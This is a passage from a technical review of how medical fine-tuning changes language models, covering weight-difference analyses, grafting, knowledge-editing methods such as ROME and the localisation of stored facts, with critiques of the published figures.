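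They also offer a possible explanation of why medical training didn't help. Models trained on one kind of task generally got worse at the others, especially when the two tasks relied on many of the same components. Freezing the shared components during training improved performance on the other task in all nine cases they tried, by 2% to 84%. Medical training may similarly have adapted UltraMedical's answer-selecting heads to the format of its training questions, somewhat reducing performance on JU and JI. Nobody has tested this, and the drop on JU was small in any case.

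### How much components change anyway

Components may also change roles during ordinary training, without a shift to a new subject. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed OLMo-7B, an open model with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as Llama-3.1-8B, through its original training, using 40 snapshots about 21 billion tokens apart and the finished model. At each point they traced which components contributed to sentences stating 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, and sorted the components into four roles. A general head contributed, on average, to more than a tenth of all the tokens in the sentences. Components in the three narrower roles contributed mainly to the names and answers, to the answers for one kind of fact, or only to the answers for particular facts.

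The number of heads with any of these roles grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role. Of the heads that contributed only to particular answers, 48% kept their role and 29% dropped out altogether. Much of this turnover happened after the model had learned the facts, so a model can keep giving the same answers while the heads behind them change. This model was already naming 80% of the locations correctly after 104 billion tokens, and 80% of the people after 293 billion.

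The heads for particular answers in the last snapshot overlapped with those in the finished model by only 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the heads on either list were on both. This figure is easy to misread because Hakimi and colleagues describe the snapshot as the one just before the final model. It was taken 838 billion tokens into a training run of 2,731 billion, so almost 70% of the training was still to come.

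Some of the turnover may also be an effect of the classification. A head needs a score above 0.1 to count as having a role, so one whose score hovers around 0.1 will appear to gain and lose its role. The MLP blocks looked much more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues used a far stricter cut-off for them (0.9) and note that it may exaggerate how general they are. The thousands of neurons in a block could also change roles without the block as a whole appearing to change.

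UltraMedical's medical training was presumably much shorter than the intervals in that study, so it probably caused less turnover. Even so, some of the difference between UltraMedical and Instruct could come from further training of any kind, regardless of its medical content. Researchers could run a controlled version of Keng and Sun's comparison using OLMo's published snapshots. They would train one copy of a snapshot on medical text and another on the same amount of general text, then compare both with the original on JU. If the medical copy's contributions were no harder to predict from the original's than the general copy's, there would be no sign that medical text in particular had reorganised anything.

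## Comparing the weights themselves

On at least 69 JU items, L17H24 favours one letter in Instruct and a different one in UltraMedical. Training may have changed the head's own weights, or it may have changed earlier components and therefore the head's inputs. Activations show only the combined result. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's can separate the two causes, because if the head's weights were identical in both models, the cause would have to lie earlier. Training usually changes almost every weight a little, so one also needs to know how much and in what way each matrix changed, and which changes affect the answers.

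A weight difference also doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. JU and JI test a few thousand inputs, and a component could behave identically on all of them but differently on others. But the weight difference combines everything the training changed, from medical facts to answer formats, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which part concerns *hydromyelia*.

Subtraction only makes sense for related models. Reordering the neurons of an MLP block leaves its output unchanged, so two separately trained models could compute the same thing with weights that don't match number for number. Models with a common ancestor normally keep their neurons in the same order. Subtraction could also help settle whether UltraMedical's developers started from Instruct or from the base model. If they started from Instruct, then UltraMedical minus the base should point in much the same direction as Instruct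 minus the base, unless the medical training changed the weights far more than Meta's instruction training did.

### Nearly the same weights

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of medical models with their originals. It covers Aloe-Alpha (from Llama-3-8B), Aloe-Beta (from Qwen2.5-7B) and MediPhi (from Phi-3.5-Instruct).

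They first ran each model on 100 million tokens of biomedical papers and recorded which MLP neurons were active, meaning that their gate value was above zero. They wrote each layer's pattern as a string of ones and zeros and computed the edit distance between the original and tuned models' strings. The distance was small in every layer, although in the Llama models it rose sharply towards the end of the network.

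Edit distance is an odd choice here because it allows insertions and deletions. Two strings can count as close when one is a shifted copy of the other, even though neighbouring neurons may have nothing in common. Counting the neurons whose state differed would be simpler and stricter. Neither measure would detect reweighting, because a neuron whose activity doubles is still recorded as 1.

The weights themselves were also very similar. The cosine similarity between original and tuned weights was 0.9975 for Aloe-Alpha and 0.9998 for Aloe-Beta. If both sets of weights have about the same length, a cosine of c implies

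length of the difference / length of the weights = √(2 × (1 − c))

which gives about 7% for Aloe-Alpha and 2% for Aloe-Beta. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the model only marginally, in a few specific subspaces. But a small change in weights can have a large effect. The general-purpose instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B has a cosine of 0.9999 with its base, a difference of about 1.4%. The base model put its reasoning between the required markers in 1.7% of answers, and the tuned version did so in 99.3%.

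### Old directions and new ones

To describe how a matrix changed, Tanwar and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input (v) and writes one direction in the output (u). Its singular value σ gives its strength. They collect the k strongest output directions of the old matrix into U and compute

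alignment = ‖U Uᵀ T‖ / ‖T‖

where T is the tuned matrix minus the old one. Multiplying by U Uᵀ keeps only the part of the change that writes in the old directions. An alignment of 1 means that the whole change does so, and 0 means that none of it does.

For the two Aloe models, the scores were 0.75 to 0.99 for the attention matrices, 0.20 to 0.28 for the MLP blocks' gate and up matrices, which hold the keys, and 0.98 to 0.99 for their down matrices, which hold the values. Tanwar and colleagues take the scores to mean that tuning mostly amplifies existing directions in attention but gives the MLP blocks new directions that carry new knowledge. If they are right, this is an important qualification to Keng and Sun's conclusion that medical tuning changed only the emphasis on existing components.

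### What a random update would score

Before accepting that reading, one should know what the measure gives for a change with no structure at all. Take a matrix with one input and three outputs. It can write in only one direction of a three-dimensional space. A random change to it can point anywhere in that space, so on average only a third of its squared length lies along the old direction. In general, for a random change,

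expected share of squared length = k / number of outputs

The gate and up matrices in Llama-3-8B each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so their outputs span at most 4,096 of the 14,336 dimensions, regardless of training. The output directions from before an update can therefore cover at most 0.29 of a random update's squared length, or 0.53 of its length. The down matrix turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so its output directions from before an update can cover the whole update.

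It matters a great deal whether the published scores use lengths or squared lengths. If they used lengths, 0.28 would be well below the random level, and the updates would be avoiding the old directions. The paper doesn't define its norm, but its other figures settle the question. It reports 11.486 for the part of Aloe-Alpha's gate update inside the old directions and 29.907 for the part outside them, and

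11.486 / (11.486 + 29.907) = 0.277

which is almost exactly the reported alignment of 0.278. Two perpendicular parts add up to the whole only when one squares their lengths. Had the two figures been plain lengths, the alignment would be 0.36. So the right comparison is with 0.29.

| Matrix | Outputs × inputs in Llama-3-8B | Highest expected score for a random update | Aloe-Alpha | Aloe-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
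| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1 | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.286 | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.286 | 0.281 | 0.211 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.987 |

Aloe-Alpha's gate and up scores are what noise would produce. Aloe-Beta has lower scores because Qwen2.5-7B has a different shape. Its gate and up matrices turn 3,584 numbers into 18,944, so a random update would score at most 0.19, and Aloe-Beta scores slightly above that. The same paper reports 0.46 and 0.44 for a version of Qwen tuned for code, and 0.35 and 0.33 for one tuned for mathematics. Those updates have structure, but they lie in the old directions *more* than chance would predict, which is the opposite of the proposed reading.

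The remaining scores depend on k. The paper's appendix defines k as the smallest number of directions that leaves out at most 0.25% of the sum of squared singular values, so the "main" directions of the old matrix are nearly all of its directions. The paper doesn't report k for each matrix, but one can calculate that, for matrices of random numbers, the rule would keep about 86% of the directions of a square matrix and about 99% for matrices shaped like the key, value and down matrices. Trained matrices tend to have more uneven singular values, which lowers both k and the expected score. Even the gap between the query and output matrices (0.75 to 0.82) and the key and value matrices (0.91 to 0.99) could therefore come from the matrices' shapes.

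Shape alone explains essentially all of the contrast between the gate and up matrices and the down matrix. It may also explain the contrast with attention, but confirming this would require knowing k. A direct check, which takes little compute, is to shuffle the entries of each update at random, recompute the alignment with the same U, and report how far the real score exceeds the shuffled one.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses the old matrix's output directions or its input directions. The old input directions can cover all 4,096 input dimensions of the gate and up matrices, but only 4,096 of the down matrix's 14,336. If one used input directions, a random update would therefore score close to 1 on the gate and up matrices and about 0.29 on the down matrix, and the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that new knowledge enters through the down matrix.

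Even a score of 1 would not show amplification. Suppose the old matrix turns input direction 1 into output direction 1, and input direction 2 into output direction 2. A change that makes input 1 write output 2 stays entirely within the old output directions, but it rewires the matrix. Pure reweighting would change only the strengths σ, so a better measure would be

reweighted share = sum over i of (uᵢᵀ T vᵢ)² / ‖T‖²

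A random update to any of the MLP matrices would score about 1 in 14,336 on this measure, so even a score of 5% would be far above chance.

*No Task Left Behind* (2025), a paper on merging models, used a ratio similar to Tanwar and colleagues' before they did. Its version compares one update with the leading directions of another, so it could show whether medical training and instruction training change a model in similar directions, although it would need the same random baseline.

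The published figures do allow a comparison of the average size of the change per weight, which matrix shape doesn't distort. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) normalise their updates this way in *The learner who does not learn*, a study of a tutoring model, so that they can compare matrices of different sizes. By this measure, the change in Aloe-Alpha is about 40% larger in the down matrices than in the gate matrices, and the six kinds other than down are within 15% of one another. If anything stands out, it is the change to the down matrices, which hold the values that neurons write. But Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the largest change is the one that matters.

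### Taking the whole difference away

Tanwar and colleagues also subtracted the weight difference from each tuned model and measured the damage. On ten medical benchmarks, Aloe-Alpha's average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 25.3%, which they take as evidence that the difference is vital to the model's performance. But by their own definition,

tuned weights − (tuned weights − original weights) = original weights

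so the subtraction simply restores the original model. For MediPhi the results agree with this. After the subtraction it scored 78.87%, and its original scored 78.85%. For Aloe-Alpha they don't agree, because the paper gives 69.5% for the original Llama on the same benchmarks.

The most likely explanation is the prompt. The restored model was prompted in the same way as the tuned one, but the original Llama had never learned to follow instructions. The restored model scored 9.4% on CareQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its answers were in a valid format 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the original model in the separate test. Most of the reported drop therefore seems to come from the prompt, and at most about three points from medical tuning.

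### Transplanting part of the difference

To learn where a change matters, one has to move part of it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, run the original model but swap in the tuned model's weights for chosen matrices at chosen token positions:

weights of matrix c at position t = tuned weights if the pair (c, t) is selected, original weights otherwise

Activation patching can't isolate the effect of a matrix, because copying L17H24's output from UltraMedical into Instruct would also bring in the effects of UltraMedical's earlier layers. A graft keeps the head's input the same and changes only how the head processes it.

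Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, on facts about invented films with real actors. They asked for a co-star with prompts like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Using the tuned weights only at the actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the tuned model's accuracy. Using them only everywhere else left accuracy close to zero.

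In some models and sentences, using the tuned weights at only the name or only the last token was enough to recover the co-star. If the name is enough, the tuned weights must be adding the new information there, and the original weights retrieve it later. If the last token is enough, the tuned weights can retrieve the co-star from a name vector that the original weights built without any information about the film. Retrieval at the last token was much stronger in the Llama and Gemma models than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

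A model trained only on sentences of the form "A starred with B" usually can't answer the question about B. The researchers used this known weakness to find the matrices behind the late route. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and a second on both orders, so both were trained on the same task but only the second learned the tested facts. They then copied weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Llama and Gemma, copying the attention output matrices and MLP blocks in the last quarter of the network restored most of the accuracy.

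So late MLP blocks can store newly learned facts, and a high-scoring late component, such as MLP-29 on JU, might itself hold some knowledge. On JU, though, late retrieval would often not help, because L17H24 can't use a meaning that first appears in layer 28 to select a definition. Late retrieval would be more useful when the model has to write a definition rather than select one.

These results come from small models and mostly from a few sentence templates. When Nief and colleagues tuned Gemma on rephrased Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, they found the same pattern, but each route was weaker by itself. Mixing two sets of weights can also disrupt a model's predictions, and some grafts shifted probability to common words like "the".

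JI is a better target than JU for studying UltraMedical, because UltraMedical shows no gain on JU to trace. On 563 JI items, only UltraMedical answered "jargon". One could graft its weights into Instruct, first only at the term and then only at the end of the prompt, and count how many of Instruct's answers to these items change. A change at the term would suggest that UltraMedical represents the word differently, while a change at the end would be consistent with a lower threshold for saying yes.

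### Reverting a change and keeping only that change

Removing a change and transplanting it can give very different impressions of its importance. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, demonstrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They tuned the last six blocks of its image network on several classification tasks and then made two kinds of edit for each group of matrices:

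cost of reverting = accuracy of the tuned model − accuracy with the group's old weights restored

gain kept = (accuracy with only the group's new weights − original accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − original accuracy)

One group contained the value and output matrices of the attention heads, which determine what a head copies from the positions it attends to. Another contained the MLP blocks. Performance drops in the table are in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

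| Task | Accuracy before → after tuning | Value-output: cost of reverting | Value-output: gain kept | MLP: cost of reverting | MLP: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 0.0 | 81 | 1.4 | 99 |
| Flowers | 78.7 → 99.0 | 1.5 | 55 | 5.0 | 86 |
| Satellite images | 47.0 → 97.7 | 1.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 96 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 6.1 | 43 | 12.7 | 68 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 → 97.4 | 3.0 | 44 | 12.4 | 81 |

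On the charts, reverting the value-output changes did not affect accuracy, yet those changes alone produced 81% of the improvement. The two groups' separate shares of the improvement add up to well over 100% because the groups can do some of the same things. Liao and colleagues compared individual images and found that both partial models corrected between 25% and 81% of the original model's errors, depending on the task. Before the experiment, they had predicted that the value-output changes would recover at most 25% of the gain, but the changes recovered more than that in every setting.

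Part of the discrepancy comes from using accuracy, which can stay the same even when the margin in favour of the right class shrinks. At 98.5% accuracy, most images have some margin to lose, and the margin fell in all five settings when they reverted the value-output changes. This doesn't explain the high retention scores. They also kept equally large random sets of weight changes, matched layer by layer, and in every setting the value-output changes recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of ten such sets.

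Another of their findings is relevant to the alignment scores. In the charts task, the eight strongest directions of the attention matrices barely moved during tuning (an overlap of 0.9993), although accuracy rose from 14% to 98%. The difference between the weights before and after tuning was more informative. Liao and colleagues translated the leading directions of each head's change into CLIP's shared space for images and text, and in 41 heads these directions matched financial concepts. After tuning on the same images with generic captions, no heads had such matches. Some match was expected because the training captions overlapped with the test vocabulary, but the comparison shows that a weight difference can show what the training was about as well as how much it changed the weights.

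CLIP's image network classifies pictures and doesn't recall definitions, so these percentages are weak evidence about Llama. But the same pair of edits can be used on Llama. If reverting UltraMedical's MLP weights to Instruct's didn't change JI accuracy, that alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that the MLP changes had no effect on how UltraMedical treats jargon. It would also be necessary to put only those changes into Instruct and measure JI accuracy again.

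### Learning and losing term identifiers

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) followed individual medical terms through training, which none of the studies above did. They used the same Instruct model as Keng and Sun and taught it the identifiers of terms in two biomedical catalogues. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms, *ataxia* is HP:0001251. In the Gene Ontology, *mitochondrion* is GO:0005739.

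Before training, the model gave the right identifier for 22 of 800 phenotype terms (2.8%). After 20 passes through the training data, it had learned 71.9% of them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also sampled 50 answers for each term from the model before training, and counted the term as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. The model learned these terms after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. They estimated a hazard ratio of about 2.7, meaning that in any given pass the model was roughly 2.7 times as likely to learn a latent term it had not yet learned as one of the other unlearned terms.

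They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The next strongest, the number of disease annotations for a term, had a ratio of 2.42 per standard deviation, whereas latent knowledge is either present or absent. Across the full range of annotation counts, the effect could easily be larger. How often the term appeared in biomedical papers made no detectable difference.

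The gene terms show more about what tuning does to the weights. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 of them and held back another 400. Of the 379 held-back terms the model got wrong at first, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point, and it had latent knowledge of nearly all of these. Identifiers are essentially arbitrary numbers, so the model can't have worked out the right ones from the 400 training terms. The training must have strengthened associations already in the weights, which is close to what reweighting means.

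The model also made mistakes on gene terms it had known at the start. It knew 43, 22 of them in the training set and 21 held back, and it got 24 of the 43 wrong at least once during the 20 passes. Terms in the training set had about a tenth of the risk of the others. The 24 terms were not necessarily lost, because the study records the first mistake and the model may have recovered in a later pass. The 22 gains may also have been temporary. When a term's right and wrong identifiers have almost equal probabilities, the model's answer could switch back and forth, with many chances to do so over 20 checks.

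Identifiers also differ from definitions because the parts of the word *hydromyelia* help a model infer its meaning but not its identifier. Still, the study makes it plausible that a medical model with an unchanged average on JU has gained knowledge of some terms and lost knowledge of others.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't examine the weights, but their terms would be good test cases for the edits that Liao and colleagues used. One could keep only the MLP changes, then only the attention changes, and test half-known and unknown terms separately each time. If accuracy on unknown identifiers improved only with the MLP changes, while accuracy on half-known ones improved with either set, that would support the idea that new knowledge enters through the MLP blocks.

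### Stored but not used

A model can also acquire a fact and fail to reason with it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models on biomedical facts that the models almost never knew beforehand. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A test question combined the two by asking which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Llama-3.1-8B recalled 98.6% of the separate facts but answered only 18.2% of the combined questions correctly.

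Dai, Rao and colleagues tested whether the information was present but in the wrong place. They took the model's own vector for the entity in the question (here, the embryo) at one layer and inserted it at another layer of the same prompt. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy on the joined questions rose from 18.2% to 45.8%. The patch adds no information from outside the model, so some of the failures must occur because the information is at the wrong layers, not because it is missing. Their explanation is that training places new facts in layers that are good enough for direct recall, often very early or very late ones, while the model combines facts in its middle layers.

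The figure of 45.8% is an upper bound, because they chose the layers by how well the patch recovered the right answers. With 32 layers there are about a thousand pairs to choose from, so some of the recoveries may be due to chance, although they report that generic disturbances helped much less. The patch still failed on more than half of the questions, so misplaced information is at most part of the explanation. Their training experiment is better evidence. They added an objective that pulled the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a deeper one, and accuracy on joined questions improved in all four models they tried, without a patch at test time.

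Their account fits the late retrieval that Nief and colleagues found, since a fact that appears only in the last layers can be used to name an answer but not for further reasoning. JU may require such reasoning, because the model probably has to compare the term with the definitions before layer 17. UltraMedical could therefore have learned new definitions that it can't use on JU. Asking both models to write definitions of the JU terms would test this. If UltraMedical wrote more correct definitions than Instruct but still chose no more right options, its medical training would have added knowledge that wouldn't show up in any multiple-choice comparison of the two models.

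## Testing whether a located component stores the knowledge

Comparing weights shows where training changed a model, but a changed matrix may hold definitions, help select answers or do something else. Keng and Sun conclude that medical tuning did not reorganise "where jargon knowledge resides". That is a claim about storage, but they measured only what components output. Testing it requires changing weights and checking how this affects the meaning the model gives a term.

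To test the claim that the MLP block in layer 5 stores the meaning of *hydromyelia*, a researcher could edit the block so that the model takes the term to mean a widening of the bile duct instead of the canal in the spinal cord. If the claim is right, the new meaning should appear in every phrasing and use, and related terms such as *hydrocephalus* and *myelitis* should keep their meanings. But the edit might achieve both even if the model stored the old meaning elsewhere. The evidence about location therefore comes from comparing this edit with equally large edits to other weights, which should work less well if the claim is right.

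### Edits that work in the wrong place

Alongside causal tracing, Meng and colleagues introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one fact by adding a simple matrix to the down matrix of one MLP block:

new down matrix = old down matrix + d kᵀ

The vector k responds to the activations that the subject of the fact produces inside the block, and d is what the block then adds to its output. The method chooses d to make the model give the new answer. Meng and colleagues edited the early-to-middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that those layers stored the facts.

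Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For many of these, causal tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and computed

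rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

They then fitted a regression to all the edits together:

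rewrite score = a(layer) + b(layer) × tracing effect + error

Each layer has its own constant a and slope b. With only the constants, the regression explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The high first figure may mislead, because most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the others. ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested. When nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation for any measurement to predict, and tracing had only 5.3% left to explain. It explained just a fiftieth of that. Hase and colleagues also tried three further editing methods and four further tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Its contribution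 was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, a situation close to the one causal tracing creates.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what another layer contributes. Suppose layer 12 adds 3 units in favour of "spinal cord" at the last piece of *hydromyelia*, and an edited layer 6 now adds 8 in favour of "bile duct". The model will answer "bile duct", although layer 12's weights are unchanged and it still adds its 3 units. The edit shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but it doesn't show that layer 6 stored the original answer.

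If this reply is right, the regression doesn't refute causal tracing, since tracing could correctly identify where a fact is stored even if edits succeed elsewhere. It also means that a successful edit can't confirm a location. Hase and colleagues accept this and say tracing and editing answer different questions. The result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because removing a fact ought to depend on where it is stored. But an optimiser can make an answer less likely by adding something that suppresses it, and the old association may survive.

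### Whether edits change knowledge or wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They argue that the edits change patterns of word use and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons has also been applied to grammar. In sentences like "Carl cures those horses", the word before the noun has to agree with it in number. In BERT, the search found one neuron for 93% of the word pairs with *this* and 75% of the pairs with *that*, and another for every pair with *these* or *those*. Setting the second neuron to zero made plural words such as *several* less likely and most singular ones more likely.

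The method finds neurons for grammar about as readily as for facts, and in the same upper layers. The grammar neurons also followed word frequencies more closely than grammatical rules. For example, zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of *scattered*, which can precede a singular noun (as in "scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. The edits seldom changed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms. On the set of sentences they affected most, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For edits to facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and the dataset.

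This is good evidence that a handful of neurons doesn't hold everything the model needs for agreement or for a fact. It is still consistent with storage in a larger set of neurons, because zeroing a few of those would leave most answers intact.

ROME changes answers much more reliably, with success rates from 96% to 100% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Niu and colleagues therefore tested whether the change carried over to other ways of expressing the same fact. Their examples from GPT-2 XL include these:

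- After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".
- After an edit that sent people with a *toothache* to a lawyer, the model still sent people with *tooth pain* or *odontalgia* to a dentist.
- After an edit from "the authors … are" to "the authors … is", other plural subjects, such as *the pilots*, kept their plural verbs.

They report that edits did much worse on systematic tests of reversal and synonyms than on the edited prompts. They also cite an earlier study in which about 90% of edits survived simple rewording, but only about half carried over to a fact that follows from the edit. For example, if an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin.

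The reversal test seems too strict, because models often can't reverse normally learned facts either, as with the co-stars in Nief and colleagues' experiment. The synonym test is fairer, but how to interpret its result depends on what the edit was supposed to change. If the model holds separate associations for *toothache* and *odontalgia*, a precise edit to one should not change the other. The synonym result is evidence against ROME having changed a concept, but it doesn't show whether the edited weights held an association with one word.

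An experimenter testing *hydromyelia* would have to decide in advance whether the target is the word or the condition. Prompts that keep the word fixed and vary everything around it test the word. The condition can be tested by asking about "dilatation of the central canal", and an edit to the word would probably not change the model's answers to that question.

### Planting a memory and looking for it

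Nobody knows where a model holds a fact that it learned in ordinary training, so nobody can check directly whether a localisation method has found it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, dealt with this by putting information in known places. (The same three researchers later developed the decomposition that Keng and Sun use.)

Their first benchmark uses 156 sentences that define things which became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training text had all been released before 2021. For each sentence, the researchers picked 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors in the MLP blocks at random, across all layers, and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. A localisation method then had to say which neurons they had changed:

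recall = planted neurons that the method found / all planted neurons

They compared five methods. The best, Hard Concrete, learns a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still produces the sentence. In rough terms it minimises

−log P(sentence) + λ × (number of neurons kept)

When 0.1% of the neurons were planted and the method flagged 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. Random guessing would find 0.5% of them. But because the method flagged five times as many neurons as were planted, at least four fifths of the flagged neurons were not planted.

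These are good positive controls, and they are unusually relevant here because the sentences define new terms. They don't show that ordinary training stores definitions in the same way. If anything, the ease of planting supports Hase and colleagues' idea of overriding, since a random thousandth of the value vectors, wherever it lay, was enough to make a model reproduce a new definition. The fact that a set of weights can hold a definition is therefore very weak evidence that it held the old one.

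The second benchmark uses texts that models had memorised in ordinary training, such as addresses, poems and famous quotations. The researchers removed the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest for one text, then measured how much accuracy the model lost on that text and on other memorised texts. The table gives the losses in percentage points for two models. The method of Dai and colleagues is the score used to identify knowledge neurons.

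| Method | GPT-2 XL: target text | GPT-2 XL: other texts | Pythia 6.9B: target text | Pythia 6.9B: other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (also learns a mask) | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Dai and colleagues' score | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of activation | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods found neurons that mattered much more to the target than to other texts, but the methods that erased the most also did more damage elsewhere. In Pythia, Hard Concrete removed about four times as much from the target as from the other texts, while Dai and colleagues' score removed almost seven times as much. The damage was greatest in related texts. For instance, erasing one postal address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Chang and colleagues point out that the methods may be at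 fault, or the model may actually use the same neurons for several addresses.

They also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over nearly all the layers of GPT-2 XL with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased the target text far more effectively, except when compared with layer 1, where removing neurons badly damaged every text. So at least this kind of memory is spread over many layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes research with a similar view of verbatim text, in which many triggers in the opening words each carry part of what follows and the model's general language ability fills the gaps. A definition of *hydromyelia* is much shorter than a memorised poem and the model can word it in many ways, so it may be stored more compactly.

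### Guided edits since 2025

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a practical version of this question, whether it helps to update only the components that a localisation method picks out. The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each component was a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one head. They compared training only the matrices found to matter most for a task with training the same number of random matrices, drawn in the same proportion from attention and MLP blocks.

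The choice of matrices to train made no clear difference on arithmetic. Across nine set sizes, from 500 to 4,000 matrices, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 71% to 76% with the located matrices and 72% to 75% with random ones. Both did better than training the whole model, apparently because changing fewer weights makes it easier to learn the new task without harming an old one.

Chen and colleagues then tried to make the model forget biological knowledge and, as a second target, induction, the skill of completing a repeated pattern (as in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs…"). They measured forgetting as 100 minus accuracy on the target, and retention as accuracy on general science questions, both in per cent.

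| Matrices updated | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

For biology, the located matrices had a small advantage over random ones in both forgetting and retention, but for induction they had hardly any. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the important connections move during training. Connections among attention matrices shifted a great deal, so a map made before training was soon out of date, while those involving MLP matrices shifted less. When they instead located the important matrices after a trial run of training and used that map to train the original model, the advantage on arithmetic became substantial. Evidently, finding where a model stores existing information does not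 establish where it will store new information.

The small gap on biology may also reflect the choice of control more than where the knowledge is stored. On two other factual datasets, the located sets contained 41% and 56% of all the MLP matrices in the model, so a random set with the same number of MLP matrices would include about half of the located ones. If the biology set was similar, the random condition overlapped heavily with the located one, and the gap would likely be small even if the located matrices held all the knowledge. In any case, whole matrices are far too coarse a unit for locating the meaning of one term.

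Other recent papers report gains from locating facts more precisely. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that methods based on causal tracing concentrate on the subject of a fact and neglect the relation, so an edit to a country's capital may also affect other facts about the country. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) had already suggested that tracing finds the entity more than the whole fact. By selecting individual neurons, the 2025 paper's method left other facts significantly more intact. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that process images and text. It chooses which layers to edit for each fact and reports better results than editors with fixed layers.

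These gains seem to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing doesn't help to choose a layer. They may come from better localisation, but a new editor usually differs from others in several ways. Testing whether location explains the gains would require running the same editor on the same number of randomly chosen neurons or layers. It is also unclear how far these results apply beyond simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses facts with a subject, a relation and an object, because they are the easiest to handle. "Hydromyelia affects the spinal cord" has that form, but a full definition combines several such facts.

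### What "stored in" could mean

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as storage. Researchers agree that parametric knowledge depends on the weights, but they disagree about whether particular weights can be said to hold a particular meaning.

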